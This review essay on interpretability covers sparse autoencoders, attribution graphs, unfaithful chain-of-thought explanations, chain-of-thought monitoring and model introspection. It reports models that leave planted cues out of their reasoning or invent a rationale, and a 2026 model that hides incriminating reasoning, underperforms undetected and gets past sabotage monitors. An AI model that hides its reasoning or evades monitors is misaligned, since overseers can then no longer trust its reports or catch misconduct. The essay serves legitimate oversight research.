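A different measurement did show that the trained models had learned something. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they were more abstract. In the random models, most features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Their result shows that we can't infer from a feature's readability that the network learned it, let alone uses it. The researchers do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models.

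### Tracing how features produce an answer

To find out what a feature does, a researcher has to follow its effects through the rest of the network. Ameisen and colleagues introduced a way to do this for one output at a time, using what they call an attribution graph. In a transformer, attention layers alternate with layers of ordinary hidden units, which process the information at each word separately.

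The researchers first train a substitute for the layers of hidden units. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of these layers instead of rebuilding its own input. Each feature takes its input from the activations at one layer and can contribute to the predicted outputs at that layer and all later ones. The loss again combines the squared errors with a penalty for active features. For a test model with 18 layers, the largest substitute had 10 million features. When the researchers replaced the hidden units with this substitute, the most likely next token stayed the same in half of the cases they tried, although they had excluded tokens that the model predicted with high confidence.

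Half is not good enough to explain a particular answer, so the researchers adjust the substitute for each prompt. They add whatever it got wrong as "error nodes" and fix the attention weights at the model's own values for that prompt. The adjusted version matches the model exactly on that prompt, but nobody can say what the error nodes mean.

With attention held fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. The influence of one feature on another is

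A = a × w

where a is the first feature's activation and w is the total weight of the direct paths between the two. Suppose a feature that promotes the answer "Austin" receives input from a Texas feature with activation 2 and weight 0.6, and from a "say a capital" feature with activation 1.5 and weight 0.4. An error node adds 0.3. (These numbers are invented.) The total is 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.3, or 2.1, so the Texas feature supplies 57 per cent of the input and 14 per cent has no explanation.

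A full graph can have millions of connections, so a program removes the features and connections that have little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explained. The researchers then label what is left and group similar features, mostly by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, using a substitute with 30 million features. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could do this by using a memorised connection between the two cities or by first identifying the state. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin".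 The graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model appears to use both methods at once.

### Changing a feature to test its label

The graph describes the substitute network, which may reach the same answer as the original model in a different way. Lindsey and colleagues therefore changed the features in the original model. If the Texas features stand for Texas in that model's processing, replacing them with features for another state should produce that state's capital. The researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

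If the label "Texas" existed only in the researchers' minds, there would be no reason to expect this answer. Damage to the model might explain why it stopped saying "Austin", but hardly why it named the right capital for the new state. The researchers had also fixed their labels before they measured the effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. In a related test, suppressing the features for Dallas weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital, as expected from the graph.

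This kind of test also addresses the worry about automated labelling. Whether a person or a program wrote the label, it implies a prediction about the model's answer that anyone who knows the state capitals can check.

A test on poetry shows that the prediction can be quite specific. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, which suggested that the model had chosen possible rhymes in advance. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the probability of the last word changed, but only if they did this at the line break. Someone who had only labelled the feature "rabbits" would have had no reason to expect the timing to matter. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they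 examined, either because the substitute had missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

These tests have weaknesses. The researchers often pushed features to a negative multiple of their normal value, which may take the model well outside its usual range. Ameisen and colleagues say they typically tried changes at several layers and used the one with the largest effect, so we can learn little from the size of an effect. The way the researchers made the changes also guaranteed some of the predicted effects on other features. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues put the most weight on changes in the model's answers.

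More systematic checks gave mixed results. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influenced another with the actual effect on the second feature of removing the first. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked the effects perfectly. The substitute's predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse many layers later.

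### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from this quarter, and even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They judged for themselves what counted as "satisfying", so another team might put the figure higher or lower.

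Ameisen and colleagues offer two measures. Completeness is the share of the important inputs to each step that comes from features or words instead of error nodes. Replacement is the share of the influence on the answer that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. For one representative graph, completeness was 0.80 and replacement 0.61. Replacement is lower because gaps accumulate. If each of two successive steps is 80 per cent explained, only 64 per cent of the influence is explained from beginning to end.

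The method fails on some prompts. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model outputs "Sally". The graph correctly attributes this to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. The model did so because the word followed another "Aunt", which the graph can't show since the method takes the attention weights as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention as well.

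Error nodes cause a different kind of failure. When someone asked for password-stealing software in jumbled spelling and capitals, the model refused. But almost every node in the graph for the jumbled words was an error node, so nobody could trace why the model had recognised the request as harmful, which people who rely on a refusal would want to know.

The substitute can also leave out steps that the model takes. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a version with a separate substitute for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark activating one another through several layers. The cross-layer version replaced these interactions with a few features in the first layer, which made its graph easier to read but possibly a less accurate account of what the model does.

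The post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* identifies manual analysis as the bottleneck in this work and presents a program that does some of it. The program tests the features on prompts that vary one concept at a time, then groups the features that react in similar ways. On two graphs about capital cities, the groups scored 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness. However, capital cities are among the easiest cases because everyone agrees on what the intermediate step should be.

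### Random directions and simpler probes

The autoencoder that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma scored 90 per cent for its labels, but they had built it to compare with much cruder ones. In one of these, the feature directions were random and stayed fixed during training. In another, the directions started out random and could move only a limited distance. In a third, the weights that determine what activates each feature were random and stayed fixed. If the usual tests measure how well an autoencoder has found a network's own features, the fully trained ones should score much higher than these.

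The fully trained networks scored only slightly higher than the restricted versions. Their main label scores were 0.90 and 0.87, respectively. When the researchers used a single feature to detect a concept, such as the topic of a news story, the scores were 0.72 and 0.69.

The most worrying comparison comes from changing features, a test that was supposed to separate the meanings researchers find from those they invent. The researchers replaced some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The combined score for both requirements was 0.72 with full training and 0.73 with the restricted version.

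In this test, a training procedure chose which of the 73,728 features to replace, selecting those that made the change succeed. With enough meaningless directions, some selection will come close to almost any desired change, so success shows that the selected features together carry information about the country, but not that any one of them stands for it. In the Dallas experiment, by contrast, Lindsey and colleagues chose the Texas features by their labels, without searching for a selection that would produce "Sacramento". Korznikov and colleagues also say that they did not test substitutes like the one used for Claude, and they do not claim that their numbers apply to such substitutes.

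The restricted autoencoders were also only partly random. In the most successful kind, training could turn each direction by up to about 37 degrees, and so determine up to 36 per cent of its squared length. With completely fixed directions, the score for changing the country fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the share of the variation in activations that another type of autoencoder could reproduce fell from 85 to 58 per cent. Learning the directions does help, but the tests barely distinguish a full search for directions from a very limited one.

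An experiment with artificial data gives a clearer reason for doubt, because the true features were known. Korznikov and colleagues packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of them, and the fourth found 43 per cent. All four reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation. They found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones, so an autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well using directions that mostly don't match the true features.

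Sparse autoencoders have also disappointed in practical use, and Korznikov and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which they generalised poorly between tasks and underperformed on applied ones. Someone who wants to detect a known property, such as a request for malicious software, may do better with an ordinary probe trained on examples. This advantage matters less for explanation, because a probe can find only what the researcher has already thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders were attractive because they might reveal categories nobody had supplied, and they may still do so. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against the method. But a researcher who finds a readable feature now has to show that an untrained network or a set of random directions would not have produced one just as good.

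Barez and colleagues report similar demands for falsifiable, reproducible claims. The California test was falsifiable, since the model could have given another answer. Outsiders can't repeat it on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic hasn't published the weights, but they can try the method on other models. Neuronpedia, an interpretability research website, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

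## Whether a model's stated reasons match its computation

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a person needs a few hours to trace how a language model reached one short answer. Asking the model for its reasons takes seconds, and researchers often trust the reasons it gives, whether in a chain of thought before the answer or in an explanation afterwards. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model, as did 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems.

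A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the behaviour. Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question because the prompt mentions that a professor favours B, then writes a paragraph of chemistry to support the answer. The explanation is unfaithful if the model would have answered C had the professor favoured C, even if the chemistry is sound and B is correct.

### Planting a cue

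Nobody has a list of a model's real reasons to compare with its stated ones, so experimenters supply one of the reasons themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue presumably caused the switch, and the experimenters check whether the explanation acknowledges it:

faithfulness rate = switches with an acknowledgement / all switches to the cued answer

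If a model switches its answer on 30 of 100 questions and acknowledges the cue in 12 of those cases, its rate is 40 per cent, because the other 70 questions don't count. This rate can be slightly too low, because models sometimes change their answers from one run to the next. If 3 of the 30 switches would have happened without the cue, the model had no influence to acknowledge in those 3, and its rate should be 12 out of 27, or 44 per cent.

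Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for chain of thought in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that their cues included answers attributed to an authority and worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. The cues systematically influenced the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations didn't mention the cues.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through problems in a long chain of thought. They added six kinds of cue to questions on academic subjects and graduate-level science. Young reports that when a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Chains of thought that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain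 the omissions. When further training taught models to exploit a cue for reward, their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. The models switched to the cued answer 10,276 times. Another language model, acting as judge, found an acknowledgement in 69.7 per cent of these cases, with rates for individual models between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent. A model's size had little to do with its rate, but the type of cue mattered a great deal:

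| What the prompt said about the cued answer | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
| Data tags on the question list it as the answer | 69.9% |
| An automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The models most often left out the two cues that exert social pressure. Young had expected them to leave out inconspicuous cues, such as the data tags, most often. Perhaps an expert's opinion attracts less comment than a stolen answer key because it is less unusual. If so, the models' explanations are least informative about the kinds of cues that ordinary users are most likely to give.

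The exact rates are not very reliable. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, almost twice the earlier one, partly because his cues were more explicit. The rate also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. For the professor cue, the judge gave 53.9 per cent, while a second procedure, which first searched for phrases such as "the professor said", gave 97.3 per cent. The judge's figure was lower because the judge had to assess whether the reasoning depended on the cue, and a chain of thought can mention an opinion without stating that it relies on it. Young compared the two procedures with each other but not with human labels.

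He also found that words associated with the cue appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, and he suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. That claim is too strong, because the prompt told them to select one answer and didn't ask for a justification. Still, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn that the cue influenced it.

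### Leaving out a reason or giving a false one

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A network's computation involves so many activations that any readable paragraph must leave most of it out. An explanation that omits the cue might still describe other parts of the computation correctly.

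The researchers generated 128 responses to each question to test whether models could mention the cue, and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would acknowledge it. For a small Google model given the professor cue, the chance was close to 0.9 with 16 responses. They take this as evidence that a single explanation often leaves out the cue for lack of space.

But the chance would rise with k in any case. If a fraction r of a model's explanations acknowledge the cue, the chance of finding at least one among k is about

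1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

With r at 13 per cent and k at 16, the formula already gives 0.89. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the chance hardly rose for some other cues, such as data tags, and they think random variation wouldn't explain that. But a lower starting rate is enough to explain it, since the formula gives only 0.08 when r is 0.5 per cent. Also, someone who relies on a model's explanation normally reads a single explanation rather than sixteen.

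Their other evidence is stronger. They measured how much of the cue's effect passes through the written reasoning, even when that reasoning doesn't mention the cue. Let p be the probability that the model gives the cued answer. Then

direct effect = p(cue, old reasoning) − p(no cue, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no cue, new reasoning) − p(no cue, old reasoning)

where the old reasoning is what the model wrote without the cue and the new reasoning is what it wrote with it. Suppose p starts at 0.10. Adding the cue but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Removing the cue but substituting the new reasoning raises it to 0.45, so the indirect effect is 0.35. (These numbers are invented.) With the professor cue, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The reasoning was therefore not just decoration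 added to a settled answer.

Reasoning can affect an answer and still misrepresent where the answer came from. Anthropic describes such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't compute that cosine directly. The prompt added that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In its chain of thought, the model gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5. The researchers traced the 0.8 to the suggested answer, which the model had in effect divided by 5. When they suggested other answers, its reasoning led to those instead. The written 0.8 does help to produce the final 4, so it would have an indirect effect, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the model had calculated a cosine. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model computed the root of 64 and gave the right answer whatever the prompt suggested.

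Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing cue doesn't prove the rest of an explanation false. They also concede that their automatic judge caught only 31 per cent of the acknowledgements, so the high rates of unfaithfulness they found with it are probably overestimates. But the planted cue changed the answer, so it isn't just one of thousands of small influences. An explanation that omits the cue leaves out the most important reason the model chose B rather than C.

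### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The cues in these experiments are artificial, but a model can also misdescribe its method when nobody has tried to mislead it. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, then used an attribution graph to trace how it reached the correct answer, 95.

The model had used two routes in parallel. In one, features that respond to numbers of roughly the right size combined to give a rough total near 92. In the other, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activated a feature for sums that end in 5. The model had in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people do. The first route doesn't determine the last digit, and the second fits 85 and 105 as well as 95. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

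When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it gives the right result, but the researchers had found the model using a different one. The explanation gets one detail nearly right, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But it includes a carrying step that the researchers did not find, and it leaves out the rough total.

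An attribution graph captures only part of a model's computation, so it can't completely rule out a carrying step elsewhere. But research on other models makes the general finding more credible. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix and add them by a method that resembles turning the hands of a clock. On a simplified dial with ten positions, 36 degrees apart, the 6 in 36 is at 216 degrees and the 9 in 59 is at 324. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. These models don't appear to use the school method either.

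The false explanation is unsurprising given how language models learn. When the training text contains "36 + 59 =", the target is "95", and a gradient step strengthens whatever makes "95" more likely. The target doesn't specify a method, so the network can learn any method that works. When the text contains an explanation of how someone added two numbers, the targets are the words that person wrote, which will often include "carried the 1". Training never compares the explanation with the network's own activations. If the model wrote that it had combined a rough total with a memorised last digit, its description would be more accurate, but its prediction error on that text would be larger. Anthropic also suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic by simulating people's explanations but has to learn to do arithmetic directly.

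Later training to follow instructions is unlikely to correct this by itself. People who rate a model's answers can't see its activations, and they will probably prefer an explanation they remember from school to a strange but true one.

### People also give wrong reasons

In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier ran a planted-cue experiment on people. He hung two cords from a ceiling and asked participants to tie them together, although they couldn't reach one while holding the other. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and many soon found the answer. Fewer than a third of them later credited the swinging cord, even after persistent questioning.

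Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson used Maier's result in a 1977 article, along with their own experiments. In one, they asked passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone who was asked about it denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour using common beliefs about what causes it. They noted that outsiders who knew only the circumstances tended to offer the same reasons.

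Maier's subjects solved the problem even though they gave a false account of how they did it, so a language model's false account of its own method doesn't show that it failed to reason. As with Ryle's wit, a model's failure to explain how it adds is no reason to suppose that someone else did the adding.

But the comparison doesn't make the model's explanations any more reliable. People's unreliable testimony is a reason to look for other evidence, as courts and auditors do, and so is a model's. Nisbett and Wilson also thought that people know a good deal about themselves, such as what they are paying attention to and what they intend to do. A person who says she carried the 1 usually did, because she learned the procedure as explicit steps. The model gives the same explanation without having followed those steps. It may also have learned people's mistakes about themselves, since its training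 text includes explanations like those of the people who chose the stockings.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, points out that an experimenter can set a particular internal representation in a model whose weights are available and then ask the model about it, which isn't possible with a person. In his experiments, eight such models did no better than chance at reporting whether anyone had altered their computation.

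### Reasoning that the model has to write down

The model did not need to write anything down to add 36 and 59. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before producing the next piece of text. For a longer calculation, it may have to write down an intermediate result and use it in later steps, as people do in long division. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, distinguish tasks for which a model must write out its reasoning from tasks for which it merely tends to. They think monitoring this reasoning could be reliable for the first kind, provided that models continue to reason in ordinary language.

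METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found good evidence for this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). The researchers took mathematics problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts and gave it a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers and the model had no options to choose from, so it could hardly guess them. A correct answer therefore meant that it had used the clue.

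The researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a note in computer code that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, counting spaces, so the answer is 4,056. To find out whether a model needed to write out its reasoning to use a clue, they measured the probability it gave to the clue's answer without any chain of thought. They counted written reasoning as necessary if this probability was 1 per cent or less, and called the clue trivial if it was at least 99 per cent. The three clues they copied from Anthropic's earlier tests, including one about a professor's opinion, were trivial for every model.

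In 21,272 runs where written reasoning was necessary, METR found only three in which the model might have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue. This result is much more encouraging than those of the planted-cue tests, but the standard was looser. A chain of thought that showed the model multiplying 8 by 2 and adding 7 could pass even if it falsely said the idea came from a dream. When METR checked only for mentions of the clue, the model often failed to mention even difficult ones. When a model needs written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning is therefore good evidence of the steps it took, but weaker evidence of why it took them.

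The result is not trivial, even though METR selected the cases in which the model had to write something. The models could have used abbreviations or a private code that people couldn't follow, but they almost never did. A more serious limitation is the unusual prompt that METR used to make the models rely on the clues. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85 per cent of the time. The prompt may also have made models more likely to discuss the clues.

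METR also tested whether a program could detect from a model's chain of thought that the model had used a clue. The program, based on OpenAI's o3, received the problem and the chain of thought but not the clue. It correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and 96.2 per cent of those that didn't. It did almost as well on trivial clues, so an unfaithful explanation can still reveal that a model used a clue.

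These rates are less impressive when misbehaviour is rare. If 100 out of 100,000 runs involve it, a monitor this accurate will catch about 99 of them and also raise about 3,800 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 39 will be real, so the alarms will need to be checked by a second method.

### Monitoring chains of thought in 2026

Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. A chain of thought is monitorable if a person or program can use it to tell whether the model is doing something dangerous, even if it omits harmless influences. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides monitorability into legibility and coverage. A chain of thought is legible if a person can read and follow it, and it has good coverage if it contains all the reasoning the model needed for its output.

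OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as reporting a "substantial decrease". Astra is better able to control what appears in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors in sabotage tasks.

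OpenAI adds that most of its evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. Those are good reasons not to conclude that Astra hides misbehaviour in normal use. But the documentation also covers tests without such instructions, according to a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The tests with those instructions matter too, because people most need a monitor to work when a model is trying to evade it.

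OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning in apparently unrelated text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits METR's results, but the limit isn't permanent, because a model that can do more before it writes anything will need written reasoning for fewer tasks.

Astra's design raises this possibility. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through some of the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing the next piece of text. The experts who spoke to Fortune feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all. They were not necessarily claiming that it had made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation,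 urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

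## Whether a network can detect and report its own internal states

When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1, its explanation had no visible connection to the activations that did the adding. But a network's later layers receive the activations of its earlier ones, so an internal state could cause a correct report of itself. Such a report is difficult to distinguish from a good guess based on what people have written about their own minds.

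### Conditions for introspection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic set four conditions for a report to count as introspective. Two of them are that the report must be accurate and that it must be grounded, meaning that it depends causally on the state it describes and would change if that state changed. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may have learned the phrase in training without examining anything.

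The internal state's influence on the report must also be internal, which means it can't pass through text the model has already written. A model that has just written three sentences about the sea can infer from them that something is pushing it towards that subject, but any other reader could make the same inference.

Finally, the model must register the state before it reports it. Suppose a researcher stimulates units that make the word "love" more likely, then asks the model what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as it would without the stimulation, and the stimulation supplies "love". The answer is correct, and an internal state caused it, but nothing in the model represented that it was thinking about love until it produced the word. Lindsey calls this missing element a metacognitive representation, a state that represents another state of the same system.

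He tests for such representations indirectly, by asking a question that the stimulated concept doesn't answer, and doesn't claim to have shown directly that models have them. The answer to "Do you detect an injected thought?" is yes or no, and pushing the model towards "love" favours neither answer.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's main technique is concept injection. To get a vector for "constellations", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about constellations" and recorded the activations of one layer just before the answer. He then subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words:

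v = h(constellations) − average h(other words)

In the test, he added this vector to the activations of the same layer, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Suppose the layer has only three units, whose activations are (2, 1, 4) for "constellations" and average (2, 3, 1) for other words. Then v is the difference, (0, −2, 3). Adding v at a strength of 2 would change activations of (1, 5, 2) to (1, 1, 8).

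In the test prompt, researchers told the model that they could inject thoughts into it and would do so on some trials. They then asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued throughout the answer. Another language model judged the answers, counting one as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and said yes before mentioning the concept. The last requirement excludes answers in which the model worked out what was happening by reading its own words.

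Claude Opus 4.1 met all these requirements on about 20 per cent of trials when the injection was made about two thirds of the way through the network. Lindsey tried many layers and injection strengths and reported the best result, so the rate might be somewhat lower for new words. In one failed trial, where the injected word was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then said that the ocean remained calm.

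In 100 trials without an injection, Opus 4.1 never claimed to detect one. Its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, because a model with that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of producing no false alarms in 100 trials (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

An injection might make the model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and the same injections didn't produce more yeses. The model might also say yes because that lets it talk about the injected concept. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that let the model name any concept if it detected nothing, and the detection rate was still 18 per cent.

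Other researchers have found the effect in models with public weights. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, which normally denied that anything had happened. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent. The model's information about which of nine concepts they had injected also rose, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, although perfect identification would take about 3.2 bits (log₂ 9). Even when the model denied the injection, the researchers found clear signs of detection in the middle of the network, which the last few layers weakened.

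The table puts these results beside one for a model with special training, which Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, cite:

| Model | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | about 20% | 0 in 100 |
| Seven older released Claude models | lower | 0 in 100 |
| Claude variants with training against refusals | varies | high in some |
| Base models without later training | no higher than false alarms | fairly high |
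| Qwen 32B, ordinary prompt | 0.3% | not given |
| Qwen 32B, with the document | 39.9% | 0.6 points higher than without it |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with training for this task | 95.5% | 0 |

The Claude figures count only trials where the model named the concept, while the Qwen figures count any detection, so we can't use them to rank the models. But the differences within each family suggest that later training and prompt wording affect whether a model reports a state at least as much as its general ability does.

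### Did you mean to say that?

Another of Lindsey's experiments tests a situation in which it would be useful for a model to consult its earlier states. Users can write the beginning of a model's answer, sometimes to trick it into complying with a harmful request. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually replied that it was an accident.

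Opus 4.1 could have worked out that it hadn't chosen the word "bread" by rereading the conversation and noticing that the word didn't fit. So Lindsey left the text unchanged and injected the vector for "bread" into the activations that came before the forced word. Opus 4.1 then apologised less often and more often claimed to have chosen the word. Injecting the vector after the forced word had no such effect, and the presence of an unrelated concept did not explain the change. The model's answer therefore depended partly on what it had computed before the word appeared.

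This is better evidence of grounding than the detection test, because comparing a plan with the output is useful to a model in ordinary conversations. But when the model accepted "bread" as its own, it also made up a reason for having thought of it. Part of the answer came from an internal state, and the rest was a plausible explanation like those Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave for choosing their stockings.

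The injection worked best slightly over halfway through the network, at a different point than in the detection test. Lindsey infers that models have several narrow mechanisms and says he found no evidence of a general one that could answer any question about the model's thoughts.

### Altered or just unusual?

Singh and colleagues argue that the detection test can't establish what the model detects. "Someone altered my activations" and "my present state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model that detects only whether its state is unusual will also correctly report whether someone altered its activations.

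They separated the two with a condition they call "gaslight", in which they tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept. This should make the model's state unusual without adding anything to its activations. Claude's weights aren't public, so they tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but both models also reported injected thoughts on many gaslight trials.

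When the models had to choose between an injected thought and no intervention, "injected thought" was a defensible description of an order to be obsessed with sushi. But they still did badly when given a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama's answers were then close to chance, and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma-3-27B reproduced much of Lindsey's result with two options but also failed with three.

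These results show that success in the original test is compatible with a general sensitivity to anything odd. They don't show that Claude would fail to tell the two conditions apart, and Singh and colleagues think models could probably learn to do so. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald reached a related conclusion from a replication in open models, which could detect that something had happened but often made up what it was.

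### Information that doesn't reach the answer

In Ferrara's experiments, eight models with between 0.5 and 15 billion weights did no better than chance at detecting changes to their own components. He altered single components and compared the models' answers with those from "sham" runs, with nothing altered. He scored them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham run, with ties counting as half. A model that always answers yes detects every intervention, but all its comparisons are ties, so it scores 0.5. The pooled AUROC was about 0.5007.

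In two of the models, a simple probe of the activations could nevertheless tell altered runs from sham ones, with 95.8 and 75 per cent accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model always gave the same answer when asked whether anything had changed, but it expressed less confidence in that answer after an intervention. This confidence separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647.

Probes alone can't show that the network uses the information, so Ferrara's other check gives stronger evidence. After training on this kind of report, a model correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs in a test with directions it hadn't trained on. So the network could use the information once training had connected the state to the answer. Without that training, these models seem to lack the connection. Other groups found detection in models with 27 billion weights or more, so size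 may explain part of the disagreement, as may differences in what the researchers changed.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a similar gap for an artificial state of pain, which changed a model's behaviour and remained readable at the point where the answer formed. The model could learn to name the state without error, but without such training it reported the state no more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. This closely resembles McCarthy's first proposal about melancholy, in which a chemical changes how a person reasons but gives her no information about its presence.

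### Knowing oneself better than others do

An injected state is a good test because the experimenter knows what it is, but injected states never occur in ordinary use. Another test is whether a model can learn something about itself that an outsider couldn't learn equally well. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, since you can know you are hungry in a way that other people can't.

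A report about an internal setting can still fail this test. A model's sampling temperature controls how randomly the surrounding software picks each word, and models can sometimes say whether it is high or low. Siyuan Song and colleagues found that these reports followed the style of the text the model had just produced. A different model that read the same text could judge the temperature equally well.

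By contrast, Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, citing both this result and another from Song's group, in which models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than those of other models.

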